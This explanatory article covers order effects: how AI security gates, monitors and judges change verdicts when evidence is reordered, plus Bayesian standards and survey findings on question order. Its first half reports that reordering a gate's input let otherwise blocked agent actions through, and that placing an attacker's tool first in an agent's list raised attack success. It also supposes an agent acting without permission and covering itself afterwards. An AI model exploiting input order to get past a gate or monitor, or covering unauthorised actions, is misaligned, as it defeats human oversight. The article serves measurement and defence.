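# Order effects in AI systems that judge evidence in sequence

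## What order effects are, and when order should not matter

An order effect is a change in a judgment caused only by the order of the material. Psychologists and survey researchers have measured order effects in people for decades. Language models show them too, which matters in practice now that models read logs, compare answers and decide whether another AI system may act.

Bounite and Iklassov (November 2026) tested seven language models as security gates in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*. Each model read a file containing the policy in force, a conversation, and the action an AI agent proposed to take next, then answered allow, block, or ask the user. The researchers shuffled the parts of each file without changing any of the content. Qwen3.8-27B changed its decision with the order on 17 of the 98 files, each time allowing the action in one order and blocking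 it in another. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most consistent of the seven, changed its decision on 7 files. Three smaller models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B) changed theirs on about nine in ten.

These shares depend partly on how many orders each model saw, eleven for most and seven for Gemini, because each additional order is another chance for the decision to change. The six models other than Gemini decided differently in 7 to 47% of pairs of random orders, but in at most 2.8% of pairs of identical presentations, so ordinary randomness explains little of the disagreement. The files have no reference answers, so the study cannot show which decisions were right, but a model that both allows and blocks the same action has made at least one mistake. Order effects are also a security problem, because whoever assembles the file can choose its order. Of the actions that these six models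 did not allow in the standard order, they allowed 71 to 86% in at least one shuffled order.

### Terms

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. A judge is a model that compares or scores outputs, answers or reasoning. A monitor is a model that reads the record of an AI agent's activity and flags harmful or unauthorised actions. The gates described above check for such actions before they happen.

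A primacy effect is one in which earlier material counts for more, and a recency effect is one in which later material does. Both terms describe a result without specifying its cause. An order effect can also be neither, because a judge's answers can change with the order without favouring the beginning or the end. Position bias, a term used only for models, is a systematic tendency to favour, overweight or miss material because of its position in the input. It covers three failures that need different tests.

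### Missing an item, misweighting it, favouring an option

Suppose a monitor reads a log of several hundred thousand tokens, in which one line records that an agent copied a password file. If the monitor flags the session when the line is near the end but overlooks it when the line is in the middle, the model has failed to find an item because of its position. Researchers can confirm this by asking the model directly whether the log contains such a line, then moving the line and asking again.

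Misweighting occurs when a monitor finds the relevant evidence but gives it the wrong weight. Suppose the monitor mentions the copied file in its explanation every time, yet puts the chance of wrongdoing at 70% when the line about the file comes early and at 50% when it comes late. This monitor would get a perfect score on a retrieval test. To detect the misweighting, an experimenter has to move that line, keep everything else the same, and compare the stated probabilities.

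A model can also favour an option because of its position among the others. A judge comparing two essays may favour whichever comes first, and an agent may pick the first tool on its list. Bounite and Iklassov measured the tool case with Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 tests in which an attacker's tool sits among the agent's legitimate ones. Sorting the list by name put the attacker's tool first, and reverse sorting put it last. Attacks on an agent running Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 193 tests with the attacker's tool first and in 118 with it last. The effect depends on the model, since the success rate changed by 2.5 percentage points or less for four of the seven agents tested.

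A changed verdict alone does not show which failure caused it. In the gate experiment, the permitted answers stayed the same and only the position of the evidence changed. This suggests that the system either missed some evidence or gave it the wrong weight, but the decisions are not enough to tell which.

### The standard: evidence multiplies

To call an order effect an error one needs a standard, and the usual one is Bayes' rule. Start with the odds on a hypothesis before any evidence (the prior odds). For each piece of evidence, work out how many times more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. That number is the likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis, the final odds are

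prior odds × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio,

and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, call this property path independence. An ideal reasoner arrives at the same belief whether the evidence comes piece by piece or all at once, and primacy and recency are departures from that ideal.

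Suppose one in ten of an AI agent's sessions contains an unauthorised action, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A monitor learns three things about a session. The agent opened a credentials file, which is 6 times as probable in a bad session as in a harmless one. It worked outside its assigned folder, which is 3 times as probable in a bad session. A maintenance ticket covers the work, which is only a quarter as probable in a bad session. Multiplying the prior odds by these ratios gives 1/9 × 6 × 3 × 1/4 = 1/2, so the odds are now 1 to 2 and the probability of an unauthorised action is 33%. The table shows the probability after each finding for three of the six possible orders; the other three also end at 33%.

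| Order of the findings | At the start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials (6), folder (3), ticket (1/4) | 10% | 40% | 67% | 33% |
| Ticket (1/4), folder (3), credentials (6) | 10% | 3% | 8% | 33% |
| Folder (3), ticket (1/4), credentials (6) | 10% | 25% | 8% | 33% |

The estimates in the middle columns differ between rows, as they should, because someone who knows only about the ticket has less reason to worry than someone who knows only about the credentials file. Only the last column has to be the same in every row. Order can therefore affect what a monitor does if it acts before it has read everything. A monitor that raises an alarm as soon as its estimate passes 50% does so after two findings in the first row and never in the other two, even though all its arithmetic is correct.

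Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes the steps easier to compare. The weight of evidence is the change in the log-odds that a piece of evidence produces. Its usual unit, the deciban, goes back to Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War and equals ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. In decibans the example becomes

−9.54 + 7.78 + 4.77 − 6.02 = −3.01.

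Zero decibans is even odds, so about −3.0 is again odds of 1 to 2. One deciban raises a belief of 50% to about 56%.

### What happens without independence

The example assumed that, once one knows whether the session was bad, one finding does not change the probability of the others. *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (2013) links this assumption to modularity, the property that the update from one item does not depend on the other items. The assumption often fails in real files, where two alerts may both come from one faulty sensor. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trains a model to take such shared origins into account when it updates on a chain of reports. The assumption is also restrictive when there are three or more competing hypotheses. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (2013) shows that if items must then be independent both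 under each hypothesis and under its negation, at most one item can change the probability of any given hypothesis.

Order should not matter even when the pieces of evidence depend on each other. Suppose a monitor reads two alerts that are copies of each other, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 when it stands alone. Whichever alert the monitor reads first adds 4.8 decibans and the other adds nothing, so the total is the same in either order. This holds generally because "A and B" and "B and A" are the same event, so a hypothesis has the same probability given either. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) proves that any Bayesian model of two judgments amounts to a single joint probability distribution and so cannot produce an order effect. Because an item may properly move belief less when it comes second, the test for an order effect is whether the final judgments differ.

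Some serious rules of belief change do depend on order. Jeffrey's rule handles uncertain evidence by giving the evidence itself a new probability, say 70% that a blurred timestamp reads 14:00. If a second look changes that to 40%, the final probability is 40%, but it would be 70% if the looks were reversed. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) notes that the rule is in general not order-invariant. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) studies reasoners who hold a set of prior probabilities and drop the less plausible ones as information arrives. These reasoners typically show a primacy effect, because they may drop a prior early that later evidence might have favoured. Neither exception justifies order effects in the gates, whose files arrived whole and with the same definite content each time.

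### When order is evidence

Two logs can contain the same two entries in a different order. In one, a manager permits an agent to delete a folder at 14:00 and the agent deletes it at 14:05. In the other, the agent deletes the folder at 14:00 and the manager permits it at 14:05. The first log describes ordinary work, while the second may describe an agent that acted without permission and got it afterwards to cover itself. A monitor should treat the two logs differently, and a test that counted this difference in treatment as an order effect would penalise the monitor for reading them correctly.

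Bayes' rule can handle this without modification, because "the permission came before the deletion" is itself a piece of evidence, alongside the two log entries. Suppose that permission before the deletion divides the odds of wrongdoing by ten and permission after it doubles them. The odds for the two logs should then differ by a factor of twenty, or 13 decibans. The order in which the monitor reads the two entries should make no difference, provided that each has a timestamp. Without timestamps, the order on the page may be the only evidence of the order of events, and shuffling the entries would destroy it.

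In practice, records are often in a different order from the events they describe. RFC 3227, a guideline on collecting digital evidence, advises investigators to secure the most short-lived material first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for AI systems, beginning with accelerator memory, the working memory of the chips that run the model. A file in collection order could therefore open with the system's last state, with the instructions that started the incident appearing many pages later.

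Later records can also explain or correct earlier ones. Suppose an alert at 14:05 records that an agent erased customer data, and an entry at 14:20 identifies the data as a test copy. A monitor should let the correction override the alert, and it should still do so if someone moves the 14:20 entry, with its timestamp, to the top of the file.

This gives a fairly clear rule for experiments, which is that they should shuffle only material that has no order of its own or whose order is recorded in the material itself. Bounite and Iklassov shuffled the members of an evidence file but left the conversation turns in place, and they want evaluators to declare before a test which collections count as unordered. They also accept that this depends on the question being tested. If an attacker can choose where its tool appears in a list, for example, the tool's position is part of what is being tested.

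People often put the most important thing first, and search engines do so by design. Even if a list has been shuffled at random, a reader who does not know this may reasonably infer something from which item comes first. A strict test should therefore tell the model that the order is arbitrary.

### Comparing randomised groups

The oldest of the three common measures is the difference in average judgment between randomly assigned groups that see the evidence in different orders. Survey researchers call this a split-ballot experiment. It suits people because they would remember the first version if they saw both. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) describes a 1998 study in which Bergus and colleagues asked 315 physicians to estimate the probability that a woman had an infection. Both groups' initial estimates averaged 0.67. The final estimates averaged 0.51 among physicians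 who read the history and physical examination first and the laboratory results last, and 0.59 among those who read the laboratory results first, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03).

When the group averages are converted to decibans, the laboratory results weighed −5.3 when they came last and −4.1 when they came first. The history and examination weighed +2.6 when they came last and +2.4 when they came first. Each counted for more at the end, which is a recency effect. As the copied alerts showed, such differences in weight may not be an error if both orders give the same total, but here the final estimates differ by 1.4 decibans.

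A group average can hide changes in individual results, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In one comparison on Agent Security Bench, Bounite and Iklassov changed only the random seed, which affected the agents only by reordering their tools. An agent running Gemma-3-27B got a different outcome in 7.0% of the tests, but the overall success rate of attacks on it was 8.2% both times.

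### Counting flips

A model that starts a fresh session has no memory of the last one, so experimenters can give it the same pair of items in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which swapping the order changes which item wins. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a "position flip" in the same way and notes that checking for flips requires a second judgment for every pair, including those whose verdict does not change.

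A judge's measured flip rate can depend on how a study handles ties. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts a strict reversal only when the judge picks the same slot in both orders, and separately tallies pairs with a tie in one order and a winner in the other. When ties were forbidden, strict reversals ranged from 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, with 1,200 pairs per judge. A study that allows ties may report a lower rate for the same judge, so flip rates from different protocols are not directly comparable.

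A flip rate also needs a baseline, because a judge that answers at random flips too. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) calculates the expected rate for two kinds of judge. A judge that ignores position and prefers item A with probability p will pick different winners in its two readings with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. A judge that ignores content and picks the first position with probability q will change its winner whenever it picks the same position twice. This happens with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below one half and approaches one as q does. A rate well above 50% is a sign of position-following, but below 50%, mild position bias looks the same as ordinary noise. On the position-only model, the study's Gemma judge followed the first position in about 88% of its choices, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 79%.

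Noise and net preference come apart clearly in a legal experiment. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had models decide appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Each model read arguments for both parties, then faced the same case with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The reversal changed the winner in 11 to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Four of their twenty model settings show the range:

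| Judge | Winner changed | First party won | Most common answer without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11.2% | 51.3% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 31.0% | 57.8% | 86% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 35.4% | 35.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 72% |

Mistral-Small strongly prefers the second party. GPT-5-nano has no net preference but flips far more often, so its answers look almost random. Someone who checked only how often the first party won would have rated it as highly as Gemini. The last column is a consistency baseline, the share of trials in which the model gave its usual answer to a case. It comes from prompts without arguments, so it only approximates the noise in prompts that include them. A cleaner baseline would come from repeating the identical prompt, as Bounite and Iklassov did.

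Repeating a judgment does not by itself guard against order effects. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found judges with both test-retest reliability above 0.95 and severe position bias, so they consistently repeated the same biased answer. The term "flip rate" can be confusing here, because *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses it for disagreement between repeated trials with nothing changed.

### Moving one item

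The third measure uses a stated probability instead of a verdict and records how far it shifts when one item moves. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models ten short experimental results and asked how probable a biological hypothesis was. One result supported the hypothesis strongly and the rest were neutral padding. The researchers placed the strong result at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 and kept the others in the same order. The score is the model's stated belief when the strong result comes first, minus the average for the three later positions, so a model unaffected by order scores zero. Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without a reasoning trace, scored +0.69 decibans, a mild primacy effect. Claude Opus 5 scored −0.27, a slight lean towards later positions, and GPT-5.6-sol scored −0.03, which is indistinguishable from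 zero. Testing several positions matters because, in one of the models the researchers had trained themselves, the strong result raised belief as much in last position as in first, and comparing only those two would have shown no order effect.

This measure gives the direction and size of a shift, and it detects shifts too small to change a verdict. A shift of one deciban could push a session at 45% over an alarm threshold of 50%, but not the session in the worked example, which is 3 decibans below even odds. A low flip rate may therefore mean that the judge is steady, or that the test cases were far from the threshold. However, the measure relies on stated probabilities. Igoe and colleagues found that those of the untrained models were poorly calibrated, so a one-deciban change in such a model's stated belief may not correspond to one deciban of evidence.

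## Survey experiments on people: findings and designs

Survey researchers study order effects mainly with split-ballot experiments, which split respondents at random into groups and give each group the questions or the answer options in a different order. Random assignment makes the groups alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from chance differences. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the order caused the difference.

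A split ballot usually cannot show which version of a question is better. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that opinions have no recorded true value to compare answers with, so researchers can only check whether the two versions agree. Order also affects answers to factual questions. In one experiment they describe, interviewers asked whether a family's income was more than $5,000, then $7,500, and so on up until the respondent said no. In another version, they started at $25,000 and worked down until the respondent said yes. An income of $15,000 or more was reported by 37.5% with the rising series and 63.7% with the falling series. A hasty "no" would make the reported income too low in the rising series, and a hasty "yes" would make it too high in the falling series, so both figures may be wrong.

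### When one question changes the next answer

The best-known question-order effect dates from 1948, when interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist news reporters and let them report to their home countries. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) reports that 37% said yes when this question came first, compared with 73% when they had already answered whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness, which makes it awkward to refuse Russian reporters after saying that Russia should admit American ones.

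Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller effect. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, broke down their results by people's answers to both questions, so each combination of answers can be counted. The column headings in Smith's table contradict his text, and the counts below follow the text.

| Whom should each country admit? | Russian reporters asked about first | American reporters asked about first |
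|---|---|---|
| Both | 99 | 125 |
| Only Russian reporters in the US | 1 | 5 |
| Only American reporters in Russia | 16 | 16 |
| Neither | 58 | 24 |
| Total | 174 | 170 |

Support for admitting Russian reporters was 57% when that question came first and 76% when it came second, so the effect was about half as large as in 1948. Few people in either group wanted to admit only one side's reporters. The main difference was that fewer people answered "neither" and more answered "both" when the question about American reporters came first, as would be expected if people followed a norm of even-handedness.

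A similar pair of questions asks whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money to help elect or defeat political candidates. In 1947, among Americans who heard the union question first, 23.2% supported allowing it for unions and 23.6% for businesses. Among those who heard the business question first, 13.3% supported allowing it for businesses and 16.3% for unions. Each group treated the two sides almost equally, but support for both was higher when the union question came first.

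Stark and colleagues used this pair to test whether even-handedness causes the effect. If it does, the effect should appear only where people initially favour one side. They ran the experiment on 11 samples in ten countries between 2013 and 2015. In seven samples people initially favoured one side, and in all of these except Iceland's, the less popular side gained support when its question came second. In the four samples with no clear initial preference, order made no significant difference. The effect had also shrunk in the United States, where support for businesses rose by 5.1 points when the question about them came second, compared with 10.3 points in 1947.

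Researchers understand the order effect in a third pair of questions less well. In 1979, 60.7% of Americans said that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion when that question came first. Only 48.1% said so when it followed a question about abortion where there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Support in the case of a defect hardly changed (84.0% when that question came first and 83.0% when it came second). Stark and colleagues also found a drop in 13 of 14 samples, although one drop was not statistically significant. The drops ranged from 3 percentage points in Sweden to 21 in one German sample, and only Japan showed none.

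One explanation is subtraction. After answering about a defect, people may take the second question to be about all the other reasons for not wanting a child. Another is contrast, in that wanting no more children may seem a weaker reason next to a serious defect. Both explanations require people to find a defect the more compelling reason. But in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, support was about the same for both reasons when each came first, and the order effect still appeared.

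Smith found another problem with the subtraction explanation. Support for the general question fell by 13 points both among people who accepted a defect as grounds for abortion and among those who rejected it, although the second group had no favourable reason to subtract. He suggested that the earlier question may instead change the meaning of the later one by making it clear that no special circumstances apply. If so, people who received the questions in different orders answered slightly different questions, and the difference in their answers need not be a mistake.

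### Four patterns, and what an average hides

David Moore (2002) used experiments in Gallup polls to distinguish four patterns in how people's answers to two questions change when each question is asked second instead of first.

| Pattern | Change when a question comes second | Subject of the Gallup questions |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The two answers move closer together | Whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore are honest |
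| Contrast | The two answers move further apart | Whether Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole are honest |
| Additive | Agreement rises for both | Whether white people dislike black people, and the reverse |
| Subtractive | Agreement falls for both | Whether two banned baseball players should be eligible for the Hall of Fame |

The reporter and campaign-spending questions follow the consistency pattern. The abortion questions do not fit any pattern neatly, because question order changes the answers to only one of the two.

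How researchers correct the results depends on the pattern. In the additive and subtractive patterns, answers to both questions shift in the same direction when the question is asked second. If half the sample gets each order and the shifts are of similar size, both averages move together and the difference between them stays about the same. In the consistency and contrast patterns, the direction of the shift depends on the question, so the difference between the averages changes.

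Opposite changes can cancel out in a survey average too. Smith examined a survey that asked about confidence in major companies either before or after six statements about feeling powerless, such as "The rich get richer and the poor get poorer." Among people who agreed with three of the six statements, hearing them first cut the share with a great deal of confidence from 33.0% to 10.1%. Among people who agreed with none, hearing them first raised it from 40.0% to 51.5%, though this increase is uncertain because the group was small (68 people in one order and 40 in the other). Researchers should still check whether an order effect depends on the earlier answer, as Smith found it did in four of the six question pairs he examined.

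Order effects of this kind can change a poll's headline figure. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll that asked Americans whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. When the question came immediately after one about President George W. Bush's performance, 88% said they were dissatisfied, compared with 78% without the earlier question.

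### Options on a card

The order of the answer options also affects what people choose, and the effects depend on whether people read the options or hear them. In 1984 the General Social Survey, a large American survey, showed people a card listing 13 qualities in a child and asked them to choose the three most desirable. About two-thirds saw the standard order and the rest saw it reversed. When "has good manners" was at the top, 26.4% of people chose it, compared with 10.1% when it was at the bottom. The share choosing "is considerate of others" rose from 24.9% when it was eleventh on the card to 39.5% when it was third, which moved it from sixth to third in popularity.

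This is a primacy effect, and in places it is large. It almost disappeared when the same people chose the three least important qualities, perhaps because they had already read the list and had fewer items left to consider. However, assignment was not fully random, and the people who saw the standard order were better educated, so the exact figures are less reliable than those from a fully randomized split ballot.

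A later experiment found smaller effects in the same direction. Batra, Gray and colleagues (2014), in *Response order effects in the Youth Tobacco Survey*, compared two versions of a paper questionnaire completed by 11,521 school pupils in Virginia and Mississippi. The researchers reversed the order of the options in nine questions. In all nine, more pupils chose an option when it came first than when it came last. The differences ranged from 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points, and only three were statistically significant.

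Rating scales show similar order effects. *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings* (Smyth, Israel and colleagues, 2019) reports a review of 150 items from 11 studies. Average ratings were more positive when the positive end of the scale came first, by 3.2% to 16.7% of the scale's length, or about 0.2 to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale.

### Options read aloud

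When interviewers read the options aloud, respondents tend to choose an option more often if it comes later. The largest body of evidence comes from *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007), which analysed 548 experiments in 149 Gallup telephone surveys from 1995 to 2000. Each question offered two options, and a random half of the respondents heard them in reverse order. The researchers measured the effect as the percentage who chose an option when it came last minus the percentage who chose it when it came first.

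Significant recency effects appeared in 19.2% of the experiments and significant primacy effects in 1.8%. The 1.8% is no more than chance would produce. The average shift was 2.19 points towards the last option. The other questions may also have had order effects that were too small to detect. With 853 respondents, the average in these experiments, an evenly divided question has to shift by about 6 or 7 points to clearly exceed chance. Detecting a 2-point effect reliably would take roughly 8,000 people per version.

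Holbrook and colleagues then estimated which features of a question went with a larger recency effect, holding the other features constant.

| Feature of the question | Change in the recency effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Hardest wording on the study's scale, compared with the easiest | +18.5 |
| Options in full sentences, compared with single words | +1.9 |
| Each earlier question in the interview | +0.03 |
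| Mutually exclusive options | −0.9 (marginally significant) |
| An opening that sounds like a complete question, compared with one that tells people to wait for the options | −1.5 |

The difficulty scale combined the number of sentences, the words per sentence and the letters per word. The first figure compares the two ends of that scale, so the difference between two ordinary questions would be much smaller. The effect of earlier questions adds up to about 2 points in the longest interviews, which had 78 earlier questions. However, the researchers found no such relationship among questions with 20 or fewer before them. Together, the features explained 17% of the variation in the size of the effect.

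The last row concerns when people start to think about their answer. A question that begins "Which of the following…" makes them wait for the options. "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" lets them form an opinion after the first sentence and then listen for the option that matches it. Recency was weaker with this second form. The answers may have been better, or some people may have settled on the first option and others on the last, so that the two biases cancelled out. Holbrook and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

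### Satisficing, and evidence against it

The leading explanation for these results is satisficing theory, which the psychologist Jon Krosnick developed for surveys from an idea by the economist Herbert Simon. To satisfice is to accept a good enough answer instead of searching for the best one. A respondent who satisfices considers one option at a time, looks mainly for reasons to accept it, and stops when one seems acceptable.

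The theory predicts primacy when people read the options and recency when they hear them, because they begin by thinking about different options. Someone reading a card starts at the top and may find an acceptable answer before reaching the bottom. Those who read on have less attention left for the later options because the earlier ones are still on their mind. Someone listening to an interviewer has little time to think about the first option before hearing the second. The interviewer pauses only after the last option, which is then the easiest to remember and the first to get serious thought.

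Satisficing should also be more common when a question is difficult and when the respondent has weaker cognitive skills or less motivation. Holbrook and colleagues found an average recency effect of 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.6 among those who had finished it but not gone to college, and 0.6 among those with at least some college. Difficult wording increased the effect strongly in the two less educated groups and hardly at all in the third. This pattern is good evidence for the theory, since a simple preference for the last thing heard would not obviously depend on both difficulty and education.

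Eye-tracking provides more direct support for the account of reading. Mirta Galesic and colleagues (2008) recorded people's eye movements during a web survey and found that respondents spent more time looking at the first few options in a list than at those near the end.

Other results fit satisficing theory less well. Kalton and Schuman report experiments from 1978 in which interviewers read out the options for four simple questions. If anything, people favoured the option they heard first, by about 2 points, although the differences were of borderline statistical significance. The theory predicts little effect for simple questions, but it does not predict primacy when people hear the options.

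Holbrook and colleagues found an average effect of 2.1 points among people aged 65 and over and 2.2 among younger people. This is another difficulty, because working memory declines late in life and one would expect larger effects among older people. An earlier analysis of surveys from the 1970s did find larger effects among older respondents, but older Americans were then noticeably less educated than younger ones, which may explain the difference.

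The evidence on interviewers' pauses is weak too. In recordings of 71 interviews, interviewers paused for an average of 0.38 seconds after an opening that sounded like a complete question and 0.32 seconds between two options within a sentence. The difference was in the expected direction but only marginally significant, and the recordings covered just one question of each type.

A rival explanation for order effects in written scales is that readers may assume the top or left end is positive, and then tick the wrong box when it is not. Smyth and colleagues tested this with eight satisfaction questions, varying both the order of the options and whether the question mentioned "satisfied" or "dissatisfied" first. When the scale started with "very dissatisfied", the odds of choosing it over "very satisfied" were between 2.2 and 42.7 times as high.

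Satisficing alone does not easily explain this. A satisfied person who reads from the negative end and stops at the first acceptable answer should choose "somewhat satisfied", and that answer did become more common, at least marginally, in four of the eight questions. But "very dissatisfied" is not an acceptable answer for a satisfied person, so choosing it looks more like a mistake about the direction of the scale. Satisficing and mistakes of this kind probably both contribute.

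Satisficing also does not explain question-order effects well. Stark and colleagues looked for differences by education in the campaign-spending experiment and found 2 significant results in 44 tests, about what chance would produce. Question order and response order therefore seem better treated as separate problems with separate causes. This distinction affects which findings carry over to language models. A model receives the whole list as text, so the explanation based on interruptions and pauses does not apply to it.

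### The QQ equality

Psychologists who model judgment with the mathematics of quantum theory have derived an exact prediction about question order. They do not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. They use quantum probability because it allows one measurement to change the result of the next. Their prediction, the QQ equality (for "quantum question"), concerns two yes/no questions A and B that half the sample answers in each order:

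p(A yes, then B yes) + p(A no, then B no) = p(B yes, then A yes) + p(B no, then A no).

Reversing the order of the two questions may change how many people say yes to each, but it should not change the share who give the same answer to both.

The model represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length one and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that direction. After the person answers, the arrow points along the answer given, and the probabilities for the next question are calculated from this new position, so the order of the questions can affect the answers. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* illustrates this with the questions about Clinton and Gore, drawing the two "yes" answers as lines at an angle to each other.

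Suppose the angle is 30 degrees. The probability that the second answer matches the first is then cos² 30°, or 75%, whichever question comes first and whatever the first answer is. Now suppose the arrow starts 60 degrees from "yes" on Clinton and 30 degrees from "yes" on Gore. The probability of a yes on Clinton is 25% if that question comes first and 62.5% if it comes second. For Gore it is 75% if first and 37.5% if second. These order effects are very large, but the share of people who give matching answers is 75% in either order.

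The result also holds in more than two dimensions. Let A and B stand for the projections onto the two "yes" answers. The probability of matching answers with A first depends on

ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA,

where the simplification uses the fact that projecting twice is the same as projecting once (AA = A). Exchanging A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged.

The prediction is demanding because it has no free parameters that a researcher could adjust to fit the data, as *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* notes. Wang and colleagues tested it in 2014 on about 70 national surveys and found that it held well. *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements*, by researchers who developed the model, calls the support "surprisingly strong".

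Smith's counts can be used to test the equality on two of the examples above. In the 1980 reporter experiment, 90% of people gave matching answers when the question about Russian reporters came first and 88% when it came second. The difference is well within sampling error, even though support for admitting Russian reporters changed by 19 points. The abortion questions fit less well. When the question about a defect came first, 62% of people gave matching answers, compared with 71% when it came second. Chance would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. If Smith is right that the first question redefines the second, this failure is understandable, because the equality depends on each question meaning the same thing in both positions.

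However, the equality can hold for reasons that have nothing to do with quantum theory. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion on both questions, but a share of people repeat their first answer to the second question. If that share is the same in both orders and unrelated to people's opinions, the proportion of matching answers will also be the same. This model fits the 1980 reporter data quite well. If 70% of people repeated their first answer, support for admitting Russian reporters would rise from 57% to 75% when that question came second, and support for admitting American reporters would fall from 83% to 65%. The actual figures were 76% and 66%. The equality is therefore a useful test of a proposed model, but passing it does not show that human judgment has a quantum structure.

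Another objection concerns people who answer the same question twice. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, argue that people asked A, then B, then A again will usually repeat their first answer to A. The standard quantum model cannot produce both this stability and an order effect, because answering B should disturb the earlier opinion. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this on 325 people with 12 sets of issues and reported results that favoured the quantum prediction. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, used a more general class of quantum models to combine the two effects, though the flexibility of that class makes it harder to refute.

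### Designs that balance the order

Survey researchers can reduce the bias in their results without settling these theoretical questions. They can show the items to different people in different orders, so that no item always has the advantage. Suppose that respondents rate four items, A, B, C and D.

The simplest design is two-way reversal, in which half the sample gets the options in the order ABCD and half gets DCBA. It suits scales whose options have a natural order, since shuffling them would be confusing. According to Mystery Pollster's *Ideology as a Diagnostic, Part III*, Gallup used it for a question on political views, reading the options from "very conservative" to "very liberal" to half the sample and in reverse to the rest. Its weakness with four unordered items is that A and D are always at the ends and B and C in the middle.

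Full randomisation gives each person an order drawn at random from all the possible ones. Four items have 24 possible orders, and 13 items, such as the qualities on the General Social Survey card, have over six billion. No survey can use all six billion, but a random selection balances positions on average. In a small sample, some imbalance will remain by chance. Among 100 people shown four items, each item should come first about 25 times, but 20 or 30 would not be unusual.

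Rotation moves the first item to the end to make each new order, giving ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each item appears once in each position, which makes the set a Latin square. The study then needs only four orders instead of all 24 possible ones. But rotation keeps the same neighbours together, so A comes directly before B in three of the four orders. If A affects how people rate B, rotation will not balance that effect.

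A Williams square solves this problem with a different set of four orders:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each item appears exactly once in each position and exactly once directly before every other item. With an odd number of items, the design generally needs twice as many orders as there are items.

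An invented example shows the difference. Suppose people rate items from 0 to 100, and an item gains 5 points in first position and 1 in second, but loses 2 in third and 4 in fourth. Suppose also that B gains 3 points whenever it comes directly after A. If equal numbers of people receive each order in a design, the average ratings of A and B will be wrong by the following amounts.

| Design | Error in A | Error in B |
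|---|---|---|
| ABCD for everyone | +5 | +4 |
| Two-way reversal | +0.5 | +1 |
| Rotation | 0 | +2.25 |
| Williams square | 0 | +0.75 |
| All 24 orders | 0 | +0.75 |

Rotation removes the effect of position entirely but leaves most of the effect that A has on B. The Williams square does as well as using all 24 orders, but neither removes A's effect on B completely, because B still comes right after A in a quarter of the orders. These two designs spread such effects evenly over the possible pairs of neighbours, but they don't give the rating B would receive on its own.

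The same designs also measure the order effect. In the Latin and Williams squares, a quarter of the sample sees A first and a quarter sees it last. In this example, the two groups' average ratings of A differ by 9 points, which equals the gap between the two position effects. Researchers who use one fixed order get the same bias but cannot detect it. Holbrook and colleagues recommended in 2007 that survey organisations routinely vary the order of answer options, and noted that most did not.

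### What balancing leaves uncorrected

Balancing removes only the part of the error that differs between orders. If reading a list makes people rate everything too highly, in every position, the balanced average will also be too high. Reversing a scale can introduce errors, since Smyth and colleagues' results suggest that some people misread a scale that starts at the negative end.

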